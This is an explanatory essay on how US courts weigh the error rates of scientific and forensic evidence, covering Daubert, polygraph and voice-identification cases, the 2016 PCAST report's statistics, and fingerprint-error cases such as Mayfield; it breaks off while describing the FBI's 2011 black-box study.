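# Known Error Rates and the Admission of Scientific Evidence in Court

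## What courts ask of scientific evidence, and where the error rate comes in

In a United States trial, the judge decides what evidence the jury may hear. An ordinary witness may tell the jury only what they saw, heard or did. An expert witness may also give an opinion, such as that two fingerprints came from the same finger or that a drug caused an illness. Jurors can rarely check such an opinion themselves, so the judge first decides whether it is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear it at all. The jury then decides how much the admitted evidence is worth, which lawyers call its weight.

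Federal judges screen expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the 1993 Supreme Court decision that explained how to apply the rule. The Court told judges to consider, among other things, the "known or potential rate of error" of the expert's method, meaning how often it gives a wrong answer. The Court did not say which wrong answers count or how many are too many. Courts have been working that out since, most visibly with forensic evidence, where a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed a stricter reading than most judges had used.

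### From Frye to Daubert

The older rule comes from *Frye v. United States*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1923. James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted to call an expert who had given him an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The court refused, writing that a scientific method must "have gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs." A judge who applies the Frye test only has to find out whether specialists accept a method, which is simpler than deciding whether it works, though the answer can depend on whom the judge counts as a specialist.

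*Daubert* began when the families of two children with serious birth defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a nausea drug the mothers had taken during pregnancy. The families' eight experts relied on test-tube and animal experiments and on a new analysis of existing patient studies. The trial judge excluded their testimony because specialists did not generally accept their approach. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the *Frye* test of general acceptance. Congress enacted the rules in the 1970s, and they do not mention general acceptance.

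The evidence scholar Margaret Berger (2011), in *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, a chapter of the handbook that federal judges consult on scientific evidence, sets out what replaced it. The trial judge is a "gatekeeper" who must make sure that expert testimony is relevant and reliable. To be relevant, it must fit the facts in dispute. To be reliable, it must rest on the methods of science, and the Court offered five signs of that, now known as the Daubert factors:

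- whether the theory or technique can be tested, and whether anyone has tested it;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards exist that control how people carry it out;
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

The Court called the inquiry flexible and said its list of factors was not a definitive checklist, so a method can fail one factor and still be admitted. The law review article *Toward a More Apparent Approach to Considering the Admission of Expert Testimony* (2025) describes the decision as both expanding and restricting expert testimony. The decision expanded it by making general acceptance one consideration among several, so that a new method with few adherents could now be considered. It restricted it by requiring judges to examine the method themselves, which they had seldom done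 for familiar techniques. The justices did not apply the factors to the Bendectin experts. They sent the case back to the appeals court, which excluded the same experts again in 1995 under the new test.

*Daubert* interprets a federal rule, so it binds only federal courts, and each state chooses its own test. Most states now follow *Daubert* or something close to it. A minority keep the *Frye* test, including several of the most populous states (California, New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania) and smaller ones such as Minnesota. In those courts the error rate is not a separate formal factor. A lawyer who wants to raise it has to argue that specialists reject the method because of its errors, or because nobody has measured them.

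### False positives and sensitivity

A method that answers yes or no can be wrong in two ways, which matter differently in court. Suppose researchers test a forensic method on 1,000 pairs of samples and already know which pairs share a source. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| True answer | Method reports a match | Method reports no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 450 | 50 | 500 |
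| Different sources | 10 | 490 | 500 |

The false positive rate is how often the method reports a match when there is none, here 10 out of 500, or 2 percent. Sensitivity is how often it reports a match when there is one, here 450 out of 500, or 90 percent. The remaining 10 percent are missed matches, or false negatives. In a criminal trial, a false positive can help convict an innocent person, while a false negative more often helps a guilty one. A single error rate for this method would be 6 percent (60 wrong answers in 1,000), which would not distinguish between the two kinds of error.

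The false positive rate also does not give the chance that a particular reported match is wrong. If the same method were used on 1,000 pairs of which only 10 share a source, it would find about 9 of those and report about 20 false matches among the other 990, so roughly two thirds of its matches would be wrong. With the even split in the table, about 2 percent would be wrong. A juror who hears "2 percent error" is likely to think of the even split, whether or not it resembles the case.

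### The voice-identification cases

When the Court named the error rate as a factor, it cited as its example *United States v. Smith* (1989), a voice identification case from the Seventh Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts. Tanya and Tamara Smith, identical twins, had telephoned banks posing as employees and ordered wire transfers of money that did not exist. The prosecution's expert, Hirotaka Nakasone, compared the twins' voices with recordings of the calls using spectrograms, which chart speech by time, frequency and energy. He thought it highly probable that Tanya, and not Tamara, had made one of the calls, and probable that Tamara had made another. Tamara appealed, arguing that scientists did not generally accept the technique.

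The judges reviewed the studies Nakasone had described at trial. Oscar Tosi of Michigan State University had run 35,000 comparisons between 1968 and 1970, with 2.4 percent false identifications and about 6 percent false eliminations. Tosi's follow-up on real cases found no errors. A 1987 FBI report gave error rates of 0.31 and 0.53 percent. Under cross-examination, Nakasone acknowledged two other studies, with error rates of 62.7 and 83.33 percent, but discounted them because, among other faults, one had used poorly trained examiners and the other had not reproduced real conditions. Nakasone also conceded that no study had included Black women, and both defendants were Black women. The court upheld the decision to admit the testimony under the Frye test, which that circuit still followed.

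*Smith* is not a very encouraging model for how to use an error rate. The figures ranged from zero to 83 percent, and the court left the jury to sort them out. Eleven years earlier, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Williams* (1978) had reported the same Michigan research with a false identification rate of 6.3 percent, which fell to 2.4 percent only "when doubtful comparisons were eliminated." The *Smith* opinion gives the lower figure without that condition. Nakasone's own record was even weaker evidence. Nobody had ever told Nakasone of a misidentification in 150 analyses, but examiners in real casework seldom learn the true answer.

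Besides the size of the error rate, the *Williams* judges had considered which kind of error the technique tended to make. Poor tapes or a change in the speaker's condition would usually make two recordings of one voice look different, so the likely mistakes were missed matches, which favor the defendant. The expert in that case had reached no conclusion in 76 percent of some 200 cases and made a positive identification in only 8 percent. The Third Circuit drew on the same reasoning in *United States v. Downing* (1985), which concerned expert testimony on eyewitness memory and was also a source for *Daubert*. It held that a judge should look at how often a technique errs and what type of error it makes. It added that a technique that is wrong more often than right is bound to be unhelpful, which is a very low bar but about as close as any of these opinions comes to a numerical limit.

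### Joiner, Kumho Tire and the 2023 amendment

Two later Supreme Court decisions filled in much of what *Daubert* had left open. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), a 37-year-old smoker blamed his lung cancer partly on PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals. His experts relied in part on studies in which infant mice injected with massive doses developed a different type of cancer. The Court agreed that the trial judge could exclude the experts' opinions, because there may be "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered." An expert who cites an error rate from one setting must therefore be able to explain why it applies to another.

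*Joiner* also held that appeals courts may reverse these rulings only for an abuse of discretion, a deferential standard that applies whether the trial judge admitted or excluded the expert. Two judges can therefore reach opposite rulings on the same method, with the same error rate, and both be upheld. Berger points out that *Daubert* has had its greatest effect before trial, since a plaintiff who loses a crucial expert may have no case left to put to a jury. And in *Weisgram v. Marley* (2000), the Court refused to give plaintiffs a new trial so that they could look for better expert evidence.

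*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned a minivan tire that blew out and killed a passenger. Dennis Carlson, an expert in tire failure, examined the tire by eye and by hand and blamed a defect. *The Supreme Court's Trilogy on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, Berger's earlier chapter for the same handbook, follows the case through each court. The trial judge measured Carlson's visual method against the *Daubert* factors, including error rate, found that it satisfied none, and excluded his testimony. The appeals court reversed. It compared Carlson to a beekeeper who has learned from years of watching that bees take off into the wind, and held that *Daubert* did not apply to knowledge of that sort. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the gatekeeping duty covers all expert testimony and that an expert must show in court the same "intellectual rigor" as in ordinary professional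 work. After *Kumho Tire*, forensic examiners who compare bullets or bite marks by eye cannot avoid questions about reliability by saying that theirs is a skill and not a science, though judges still have latitude to decide whether error rate is an appropriate test of their methods.

Rule 702 changed on December 1, 2023. According to *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments* (2023), the committee that drafts the federal rules had grown concerned that courts were failing to vet expert evidence properly in criminal cases. The amended rule requires the side offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement of reliability. It also requires that the expert's opinion reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts, which the committee's notes call "especially pertinent" to forensic evidence. "More likely than not" describes how sure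 the judge must be that the testimony is reliable, so a method that gives the right answer more than half the time does not pass on that basis alone.

### A factor without a number

No Supreme Court decision specifies an acceptable error rate. Schachtman Law's *Judicial Control of the Rate of Error in Expert Witness Testimony* (2015), a litigator's commentary, argues that the justices gave little guidance on which errors matter, how to quantify them, or how much error is too much. The factor is hard to apply partly because it suits some kinds of evidence better than others. A fingerprint comparison has a right answer, and researchers can count how often examiners get it wrong. A study of whether Bendectin causes birth defects addresses a single question, so it has a margin of statistical uncertainty but no comparable rate of wrong answers. *Daubert's Error Rate*, the same commentator's list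 of rulings, includes several in which, on this reading, judges confused the two.

The word "potential" loosens the factor further. A known rate requires that someone has tested the method on samples with known answers, but a potential rate seems to require only some account of how often the method might go wrong, and judges have accepted quite thin accounts. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit upheld the use of DNA evidence with no quantified error rate, because the government had shown that false positives were rare. In 2006 the Fourth Circuit upheld testimony from a forensic chemist who could give no rate, because reviews had found no errors in the chemist's work. A federal judge in New Jersey rejected a defendant's objection that the government had not quantified its laboratory's errors.

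Other judges have treated a missing error rate as a reason to exclude evidence. The same list includes a civil engineer who testified about boat design, an industrial hygienist in a suit against the Long Island Rail Road, and an engineer who thought a wood-carving tool was defective. Judges excluded their testimony wholly or partly because they could supply no error rate. These were civil suits, whereas the three cases in the paragraph above were criminal prosecutions in which the government offered the evidence. A lawyer's selection is not a random sample, so the contrast proves little by itself, but it is consistent with the concern about criminal cases that led the rules committee to act in 2023.

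Earlier research had suggested that judges used the error rate less than the other Daubert factors. Meixner and Seidman Diamond (2014) thought this might be because researchers had looked only for explicit mentions. In *The Hidden Daubert Factor*, they examined 208 federal district court cases and counted the words judges spent on each factor and on other considerations. They counted as error-rate analysis both explicit mentions and any passage in which a judge directly assessed the validity of the expert's method, on the theory that a judge who finds a flaw in a method is judging its potential to err, even without giving a number. Under this broader definition, error-rate analysis was significantly more common and longer than analysis under any other factor, and it predicted whether the judge admitted the evidence.

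The result is good evidence that judges engage with methods rather than simply defer to peer review or general acceptance. It shows that they use error rates only if one accepts the definition. A judge can discuss small samples and poor controls at length without asking how often the method is wrong, which is the question that matters for a forensic comparison.

It is also doubtful that many judges would know how to use an error rate. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for a study published in *Law and Human Behavior* in 2001. The judges overwhelmingly supported the gatekeeping role, including in states that had not adopted *Daubert*. But when asked to explain the *Daubert* factors, only 4 percent showed a clear understanding of error rate, and 5 percent of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. The survey is now 25 years old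 and covered no federal judges, so it does not show how well today's federal judges understand error rate. Chief Justice Rehnquist had foreseen the problem in his partial dissent in *Daubert*, where he doubted that Rule 702 required judges to become "amateur scientists."

### Polygraph tests

Courts have mostly excluded the polygraph, the descendant of the test that James Frye took, even though researchers have tested it many times. It records bodily signs such as blood pressure while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. The *Williams* judges, while admitting voice spectrograms, wrote in a note that the polygraph was far more speculative because its examiner must judge credibility, which the machine does not measure. Practice has varied, however, and the Seventh Circuit noted in *Smith* that its trial judges had long had discretion to admit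 polygraph results, even though the reliability of those results was still disputed.

*Daubert* at first seemed to improve the polygraph's chances of admission. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Frank Javier Cordoba*, police had found 300 kilograms of cocaine in a van Cordoba was driving, and he had taken a polygraph test that supported his claim not to have known about it. The trial judge excluded the test under a flat ban, and in 1996 the appeals court held that *Daubert* had overruled the ban. The trial judge then excluded the test again, finding among other things that nobody had a reliable error rate for polygraph tests in real life, and this time the appeals court affirmed. A federal judge in Oregon reasoned similarly in 2000. According to Schachtman Law, the rate claimed for the test came from highly controlled situations, and false positives reached 10 percent under real-world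 conditions. The federal judge Jed Rakoff later suggested that an error rate of 13 percent in reading polygraphs would probably be too high for admission, one of the few times a judge has put a figure on the error-rate factor.

The Supreme Court considered polygraph evidence in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). Edward Scheffer, an airman who worked as an informant on drug cases, had failed a urine test for methamphetamine but passed a polygraph in which he denied using drugs. Military Rule of Evidence 707 (unrelated to the draft federal rule 707 on AI output) bars polygraph evidence from courts-martial. Scheffer argued that the ban violated his constitutional right to present a defense. Eight justices upheld it. Justice Thomas's main opinion cited one source that put the accuracy of the common form of the test at about 87 percent in laboratory studies, and another that put it little above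 chance based on field studies. He reasoned that the government could reasonably exclude all polygraph evidence because the research was so divided.

Thomas also argued that a lie detector would intrude on the jury's task of deciding who is telling the truth. This argument did not depend on the test's accuracy, and only three other justices joined it. Four more, in a concurrence by Justice Kennedy, agreed that the Constitution permitted a total ban but doubted that the ban was wise.

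## The PCAST report of 2016 and its test for a known error rate

Judges who excluded polygraph tests could cite studies with conflicting results, but the Supreme Court had not explained in *Daubert* what makes a study good enough to supply an error rate. In September 2016 PCAST, a group of scientists and engineers whom the president appoints to advise the White House, proposed a standard for forensic evidence. Eric Lander, who headed the Broad Institute, a genomics research center, led the working group that prepared the report.

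President Obama had asked PCAST in 2015 what more scientists could do to ensure that forensic evidence was valid. In 2009 the National Research Council, the research arm of the national science academies, had concluded that courts were hearing a good deal of forensic evidence that nobody had meaningfully validated. By 2016 DNA testing in old cases had led to 342 exonerations, and in many of those cases experts had wrongly told juries that similar hairs, bullets, bite marks or shoe prints implicated the defendant.

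PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) covers feature-comparison methods, in which an examiner compares patterns in two samples to decide whether a trace from a crime scene came from a particular person or object. The council reviewed more than 2,000 papers and consulted a panel of legal experts and statisticians that included nine current or former federal judges, among them Jed Rakoff. The advisers checked the draft for factual accuracy but did not endorse its conclusions.

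### Foundational validity and validity as applied

PCAST divided scientific validity into two parts, each matching a requirement of Rule 702. Foundational validity means that adequate studies have shown a method to be repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result from the same samples), reproducible (different examiners get the same result) and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. This corresponds to the requirement in Rule 702 for "reliable principles and methods." Validity as applied means that the examiner in the case used the method reliably and reported the result honestly. Even a foundationally valid method can give a worthless result if, for example, the laboratory mixes up two samples.

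The council wrote that it was setting out scientific standards and leaving legal ones to judges, but the two are hard to separate. If "reliable methods" in Rule 702 means methods with foundational validity, a judge should exclude any method without it. Yet PCAST found that firearms comparison lacked foundational validity and then wrote that the courts should decide whether to admit such evidence. A judge could therefore accept the council's scientific criticism and admit the evidence anyway.

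### Why subjective methods need black-box studies

PCAST called a method objective if its steps are defined in enough measurable detail that software, or a person using little judgment, could carry them out. The standard analysis of DNA from one person is an example. Researchers can check each step separately and work out how accurate the whole method is. In a subjective method, such as comparing fingerprints or bullets by eye, the examiner decides which features matter and how much similarity is enough. There are no fixed steps to check, so PCAST treated the procedure as a black box inside the examiner's head. The only way to learn how often it fails is to give many examiners many problems with known answers and count the mistakes.

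The council rejected the usual substitutes for such studies. Casework cannot supply an error rate because examiners rarely find out whether they were right. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified to an error rate of one in 11 million because the bureau knew of one mistake among 11 million identifications. That figure is right only if every mistake had come to light. Certification, written protocols and codes of ethics are no substitute either, since pseudoscientific fields can have them too. Jurors also cannot judge a match by looking at it. PCAST quoted a federal judge, John Potter, who wrote in 1991 that without a probability jurors cannot tell whether a shared pattern is "as common as pictures with two eyes" or as rare as a famous painting.

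A black-box study has to meet six conditions:

1. It includes enough examiners and enough samples, and the samples resemble those in real cases. A study of clean, complete fingerprints says little about smudged partial ones.
2. Neither the examiners nor the people they deal with know the right answers.
3. The researchers fix the design and the analysis in advance and do not change them after seeing the results.
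4. The people who run or oversee the study have no stake in how it comes out.
5. Other scientists can inspect the data, the software and the results.
6. Several separate groups have done such studies and reached similar conclusions.

These conditions establish the method's error rate. Validity as applied also requires that the individual examiner has taken proficiency tests on realistic samples and hands over the laboratory notes. PCAST was skeptical of existing tests, noting that the president of the leading American testing firm had said publicly that the forensic community favors easy ones. It preferred blind tests, which a laboratory mixes into ordinary casework so that examiners do not know they are being tested. The council thought it unrealistic to require these in 2016 but expected large laboratories to use them widely within five years. In court, the examiner should report the method's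 false positive rate and sensitivity, show that the studies used samples relevant to the case, and never claim "100 percent certainty" or an error rate of zero.

### Calculating the upper bound

A study that finds no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. Suppose a method's true false positive rate is *p*. The chance that it correctly handles one pair of samples from different sources is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it handles *n* independent pairs without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect score would happen only 5 percent of the time:

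(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Different-source trials, no errors | Upper 95 percent bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 25 | 11 percent (about 1 in 9) |
| 59 | just under 5 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent |
| 299 | just under 1 percent |

For larger studies with no errors, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of trials. When a study does find errors, the bound is still the true error rate at which a result that good or better would occur only 5 percent of the time. In the invented example in the previous section, with 10 false positives in 500 different-source pairs, the estimate is 2 percent and the upper bound is about 3.4 percent. PCAST used the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, method and accepted three others. For 100 trials without an error, the four methods give bounds between 1.9 and 3.2 percent.

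PCAST wanted juries to hear the upper bound because understating the false positive rate is more dangerous than overstating it. The bound is cautious, and the same results are usually compatible with rates well below the estimate. If the true rate were at the bound, a study would find this few false positives about 5 percent of the time. PCAST's own explanation, that there is a 5 percent chance the true rate is higher, is a little loose. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If ten examiners judge ten pairs each and one of them is careless, the mistakes will cluster, and the 100 answers will provide less information than 100 independent trials would.

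### The 5 percent ceiling

PCAST also set a numerical limit on error rates, which the Supreme Court never did. For a method to count as reliable, its false positive rate "should certainly be less than 5 percent," and perhaps much less depending on its use. The council did not explain how it chose this figure. Five percent is the customary threshold for statistical significance in many sciences, but that convention was not designed for deciding what a jury may hear. The Department of Justice released a critique of PCAST's firearms findings, with the objection that PCAST had cited nothing to show that the figure was a generally accepted standard, and this objection seems right.

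It is also unclear whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the upper bound. If it applies to the bound, a study needs at least 59 different-source trials with no errors, or 93 with one error. PCAST does not seem to have applied it to the bound, since it accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid although one of the two studies it relied on had an estimated rate of 1 in 24 (4.2 percent) and an upper bound of 1 in 18 (5.6 percent).

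### Leaving out inconclusive answers

Examiners often call a comparison inconclusive, meaning that the samples support neither a match nor an exclusion. PCAST said that the false positive rate given to a jury should leave inconclusive answers out of the denominator. In its extreme example, a method tested 1,000 times gives 990 inconclusive answers, 10 false positives and no correct answers. Dividing the false positives by all 1,000 tests gives an error rate of 1 percent, but all 10 conclusive answers were wrong, so the rate without the inconclusive answers is 100 percent.

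The rule exists because prosecutors seldom use an inconclusive result against a defendant. A defendant facing a reported match needs to know how the method performs when examiners reach a conclusion. Excluding inconclusives has a smaller effect in ordinary studies, but it still matters. If examiners judge 500 different-source pairs and report 10 matches, 300 exclusions and 190 inconclusives, the false positive rate is 2 percent of all answers but 3.2 percent of conclusive ones.

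### From an error rate to the chance that a match is right

The chance that a reported match is right depends partly on how likely a shared source was before the test, as the earlier example of 1,000 pairs showed. A false positive rate of 1 percent therefore does not mean that a reported match is 99 percent likely to be right.

According to the formula in PCAST's appendix, the chance that a match is right is the Bayes factor divided by the sum of the Bayes factor and the prior odds against a shared source. The Bayes factor is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, and it measures how strongly a match favors a shared source. The prior odds are estimated from everything else known about the case.

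A method with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent has a Bayes factor of 90 for a match. Suppose that one of 100 people left a trace and no other evidence points to any of them. The odds against any one person are 99 to 1 before testing, so a match with that person is correct with probability 90 / (90 + 99), or about 48 percent. Testing all 100 people would produce, on average, 0.9 true matches and 0.99 false ones, which gives the same probability.

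If other evidence had already made the suspect as likely as not to be the source, the match would be right about 99 percent of the time. If the police had instead found the suspect by searching a database of 100,000 people, some statisticians would put the odds before the match at 100,000 to 1 against the suspect being the source, and the chance that the match was right would fall below one in a thousand.

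PCAST did not ask courts to present this calculation to juries. People can disagree widely about the prior odds, and many jurors may not follow how they affect the result. The council noted that some commentators would simply tell jurors the sensitivity and the false positive rate and let them weigh these against the other evidence. A juror who hears that a test is wrong 1 time in 100, and that two witnesses saw the defendant 1,000 miles away, might sensibly conclude that the test was wrong in this case.

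### PCAST's findings on seven methods

The council examined six methods in detail and reviewed the Justice Department's own case for a seventh, the comparison of hairs under a microscope.

| Method | Foundational validity | Error figures PCAST cited |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture of two | Established | Chance matches extremely rare; human error much more likely |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Not established when examiners rely on judgment; established for some software on three-person mixtures if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA | No overall rate |
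| Fingerprints left at a scene | Established | Upper bounds of 1 in 306 (FBI study) and 1 in 18 (Miami-Dade police study) |
| Firearms | Not established; only one suitable study | 1 in 66, could be as high as 1 in 46 |
| Bite marks | Far from established | Typically above 10 percent, in poorly designed studies |
| Shoe prints, matched to one particular shoe | Not established; no suitable study | None |
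| Hair under a microscope | Not established | DNA contradicted 9 of 80 FBI matches (11 percent) |

The hair figure is the share of reported matches that were wrong, not a false positive rate, so it depends partly on how many of the hairs really came from the people the FBI compared them with. It still shows that a hair match could be badly misleading. FBI examiners had made those 80 matches in real cases, and the bureau's own scientists found the errors.

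### Objections and replies

The FBI responded on the day PCAST released the report. It agreed that forensic science needs high standards and more research, but objected that PCAST had made up its own criteria, had not explained how many studies were enough, and had ignored numerous published studies that seemed to meet those criteria. The FBI wrote that this omission discredited the report as a thorough evaluation.

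PCAST asked the Justice Department and others to name the missing studies. Twenty-six parties replied, citing more than 400 papers, most of which the council had already reviewed. In an addendum approved on January 6, 2017, PCAST (2017) reported that the Department had said in late December that it had no additional studies to offer. The council also wrote that validity should require at least two properly designed studies. This refutes the claim about missing research but does less to answer the complaint about invented criteria, since the need to replicate a result does not by itself make two the right number of studies.

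The FBI also objected to using proficiency tests to measure how often an examiner is right. It quoted the National Research Council, which had recommended blind proficiency tests to check a worker's accuracy, not to determine error rates. PCAST had drawn much the same distinction, calling for black-box studies to establish a method's error rate and proficiency tests to show whether a particular examiner could use the method.

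Crime laboratories objected more broadly. The American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories (2016), a membership body for laboratory professionals, complained that the working group included no forensic practitioners and noted that Lander sat on the board of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. It accused PCAST of ignoring "overwhelming evidence" of reliability but cited no study. The American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors also published criticism of the report's methodology, as Kaminar notes in a journal for Texas prosecutors. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences, however, treated the findings as notice that some methods needed validation and improvement, though it did not endorse every statement in the report.

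In the addendum, PCAST responded to the argument by many forensic organizations that a subjective method could be shown to be valid without black-box tests, but not to the accusation of bias. PCAST wrote that none of the organizations had identified another way to show validity. Research showing that no two fingerprints are identical may be a good reason to develop a method, but it does not show how often examiners confuse similar prints.

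Fingerprint specialists on a federal standards body compared their work to medicine, where doctors often rely on experience when studies are lacking. PCAST replied that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that no rule of evidence governs their judgments. The specialists also worried that requiring black-box studies would use up money needed to develop objective methods. PCAST partly agreed, saying the money would be better spent on objective methods where good studies already existed, as for fingerprints.

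Hair examiners on the same standards body conceded that nobody knew their error rate but denied that this made the discipline "any less scientific." PCAST considered the error rate the central issue and wrote that, without a false positive rate, hair comparison had no scientific foundation as a way of linking a hair to a person.

PCAST had urged the Justice Department not to offer testimony based on methods without adequate studies or, if it had to, to tell the court that the studies were lacking. The Department's main response in 2016 was Attorney General Loretta Lynch's announcement that it "will not be adopting the recommendations related to the admissibility of forensic science evidence." Democracy Forward's *Request for Correction Under the Information Quality Act* (2021), a legal group's petition on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes this statement and adds that Lynch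 acknowledged the report's contribution to science. In its addendum, PCAST did not address Lynch's refusal directly, but it urged judges to make sure that juries heard the error rates, whatever the judges decided about admissibility.

The Department of Justice published a longer rebuttal in January 2021, by which time several courts had cited PCAST when limiting firearms testimony. It argued that examiners compare patterns by eye and state conclusions in words rather than measuring anything, so PCAST was wrong to hold them to the standards of metrology, the science of measurement. It also argued that PCAST had cited no authority for requiring every study to meet all six of its conditions. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on clinical trials, which PCAST had cited as an analogy, is not binding, and international laboratory standards let each laboratory design its own validation studies.

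This statement came four years after the addendum, and PCAST never replied to it, but PCAST's earlier work answers part of it. A black-box study requires examiners only to give answers that are right or wrong, such as "these bullets came from this gun," not to measure anything. The Department's objection to the conditions as a package is stronger. The Department conceded that no single condition was controversial, but PCAST itself had not applied them rigidly. It had accepted the FBI's study of fingerprint comparison, although the FBI uses fingerprint evidence and so arguably has a stake in the result. The addendum also allowed that scientists may debate how to design a study, but not whether they must test a method.

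Democracy Forward petitioned the Department to withdraw the statement, arguing that it quibbled over terminology and never addressed the finding that bite-mark analysis is too flawed to validate.

The press release that accompanied the statement, *Justice Department Publishes Statement on 2016 President's Council of Advisors*, added that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner or case. PCAST had already accepted much of this, writing that accuracy varies considerably among examiners and may depend on the quality of the print, which is why it wanted each examiner tested on samples like those in casework. If an average rate is a poor guide to a particular examiner, the court also needs a measurement of that examiner's accuracy.

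## Latent fingerprints, measured after a century of use

Police had used fingerprints as evidence for about a century before anyone ran a large study of how often examiners make mistakes. The FBI Laboratory published the first one in 2011. By then, courts had already decided, with few exceptions, that examiners could testify without such a study. Justice Department witnesses used to tell courts that the error rate of fingerprint comparison was zero. Much later, the department objected that no single error rate applies to every examiner.

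### How an examiner compares two prints

A latent print is the impression a finger leaves by accident on a surface, and it is often partial, smudged or distorted. Police take a known print under controlled conditions, for example at an arrest. The examiner's task is to decide whether the same finger made both.

Most American examiners follow a sequence called ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. They first study the latent print and decide whether it has enough detail to compare. They then set it beside the known print of a suspect, or of a candidate found by a computer search of a database. Overall ridge patterns, such as loops and whorls, can only rule a person out, since many people share each pattern. To identify someone, the examiner looks for agreement in finer details, such as the points where a ridge ends or splits (minutiae). The examiner then reports an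 identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result, and a second examiner may verify it.

The sequence includes no rule for how much agreement is enough. According to PCAST, some examiners look for a particular number of matching features, such as eight or twelve, and others do not. Some exclude a suspect over a single difference that distortion cannot explain, while others discount apparent differences if enough features agree. The known print can also influence what the examiner sees in the latent one. FBI scientists reported in 2015 that in more than 90 percent of identifications, examiners changed the features they had marked on the latent print after seeing the known one. In many laboratories, the verifying examiner also knows the first examiner's conclusion.

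### Llera Plaza and Mitchell

In *United States v. Llera Plaza*, a federal drug and murder case in Philadelphia, Judge Louis Pollak ruled on fingerprint evidence twice within about two months. In January 2002 he held that examiners could show the jury similarities and differences between prints but could not say that a print came from a particular person. He accepted that fingerprints are unique and permanent, but found that nobody had properly tested the examiners' judgments, that their error rate was unknown, and that they shared no uniform standard for declaring a match.

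The government asked Judge Pollak to reconsider, and he held a hearing. FBI examiners had scored almost perfectly on the bureau's proficiency tests, but a former Scotland Yard examiner testified that the tests were far too easy, and Pollak was also unimpressed by them. He found it significant, however, that English courts accepted identifications without requiring a fixed number of matching points. In March he reversed himself and admitted the testimony in full because he had found no evidence that FBI examiners made mistakes at an unacceptable rate.

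The hearing had not produced a measured error rate. In January Pollak had counted the lack of one against the government, which was offering the evidence, but in March he in effect counted it against the defendants. The March approach is hard to reconcile with the usual rule that the side offering expert testimony must show that it is reliable.

*United States v. Mitchell* (2004) concerned an armored-car robbery, also in Philadelphia, and two thumbprints from the getaway car. The government's witnesses distinguished the method's error rate, which they put at zero, from the errors of the people who used it. This was the profession's standard position. According to a later Justice Department account quoted by PCAST, examiners commonly testified that the method "would always produce the correct conclusion" if correctly applied, and that any mistake was human error.

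The argument that errors come only from misapplying ACE-V, and never from the method itself, is circular. ACE-V has no fixed rule for declaring a match, so the examiner's judgment is part of the method. If every wrong answer counts as proof that someone misapplied the method, no result could show that the method itself produces errors. A jury also needs to know how often identifications are wrong, whatever the cause.

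The Third Circuit upheld the admission of the fingerprint evidence without relying on an error rate of zero. It acknowledged that nobody had precisely quantified the rate but concluded that every available method of estimating it suggested it was very low. It gave weight to the fact that few false identifications had come to light even though defendants had a strong incentive to find them. The small number of known errors is weak evidence of a low rate, because few defendants can pay for a second examiner and a conviction usually ends the search for mistakes.

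### The Mayfield error

The court decided *Mitchell* on April 29, 2004. A week later the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, in connection with the Madrid commuter train bombings that had killed more than 190 people that March. Spanish police had found a latent print on a bag of detonators, and an FBI database search had returned Mayfield's print among the candidates. An FBI examiner declared a match with "100 percent certainty," and colleagues verified it. Spanish authorities could not confirm the match and later identified the print as another man's. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody, and the FBI withdrew the identification and apologized.

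Reviewers concluded that the examiners had reasoned backward from Mayfield's print. The first examiner had marked seven points on the latent print and later reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield. The database search had also made the task harder. Searching the prints of millions of people returns the most similar ones, so an innocent candidate's print is likely to look unusually like the source's. Verification had not caught the error, since the verifiers knew they were checking an identification.

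In 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five examiners pairs of prints that they had themselves judged to match five years earlier, and led them to believe that these were the prints from the Mayfield error. Four of the five no longer reported a match. The experiment shows that an examiner's answer can depend on information that is not in the prints, but the sample is too small to estimate how often this happens.

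In *Maryland v. Rose* (2007), a state judge in Baltimore County cited the Mayfield error when excluding fingerprint identifications from a capital murder trial. Federal prosecutors then took over the case, and in 2009 a federal judge admitted the evidence. Meanwhile, an FBI committee that reviewed the science after the Mayfield error had recommended that the bureau test its examiners' accuracy.

### The FBI study and the Miami-Dade study

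*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports a black-box study of 169 practicing examiners. Each examiner received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, of which 520 pairs came from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the different-finger pairs hard, the researchers took them from difficult comparisons that arose in searches of the FBI's database of 58 million people. Software presented each pair and recorded the answer, and examiners could not return to earlier pairs.

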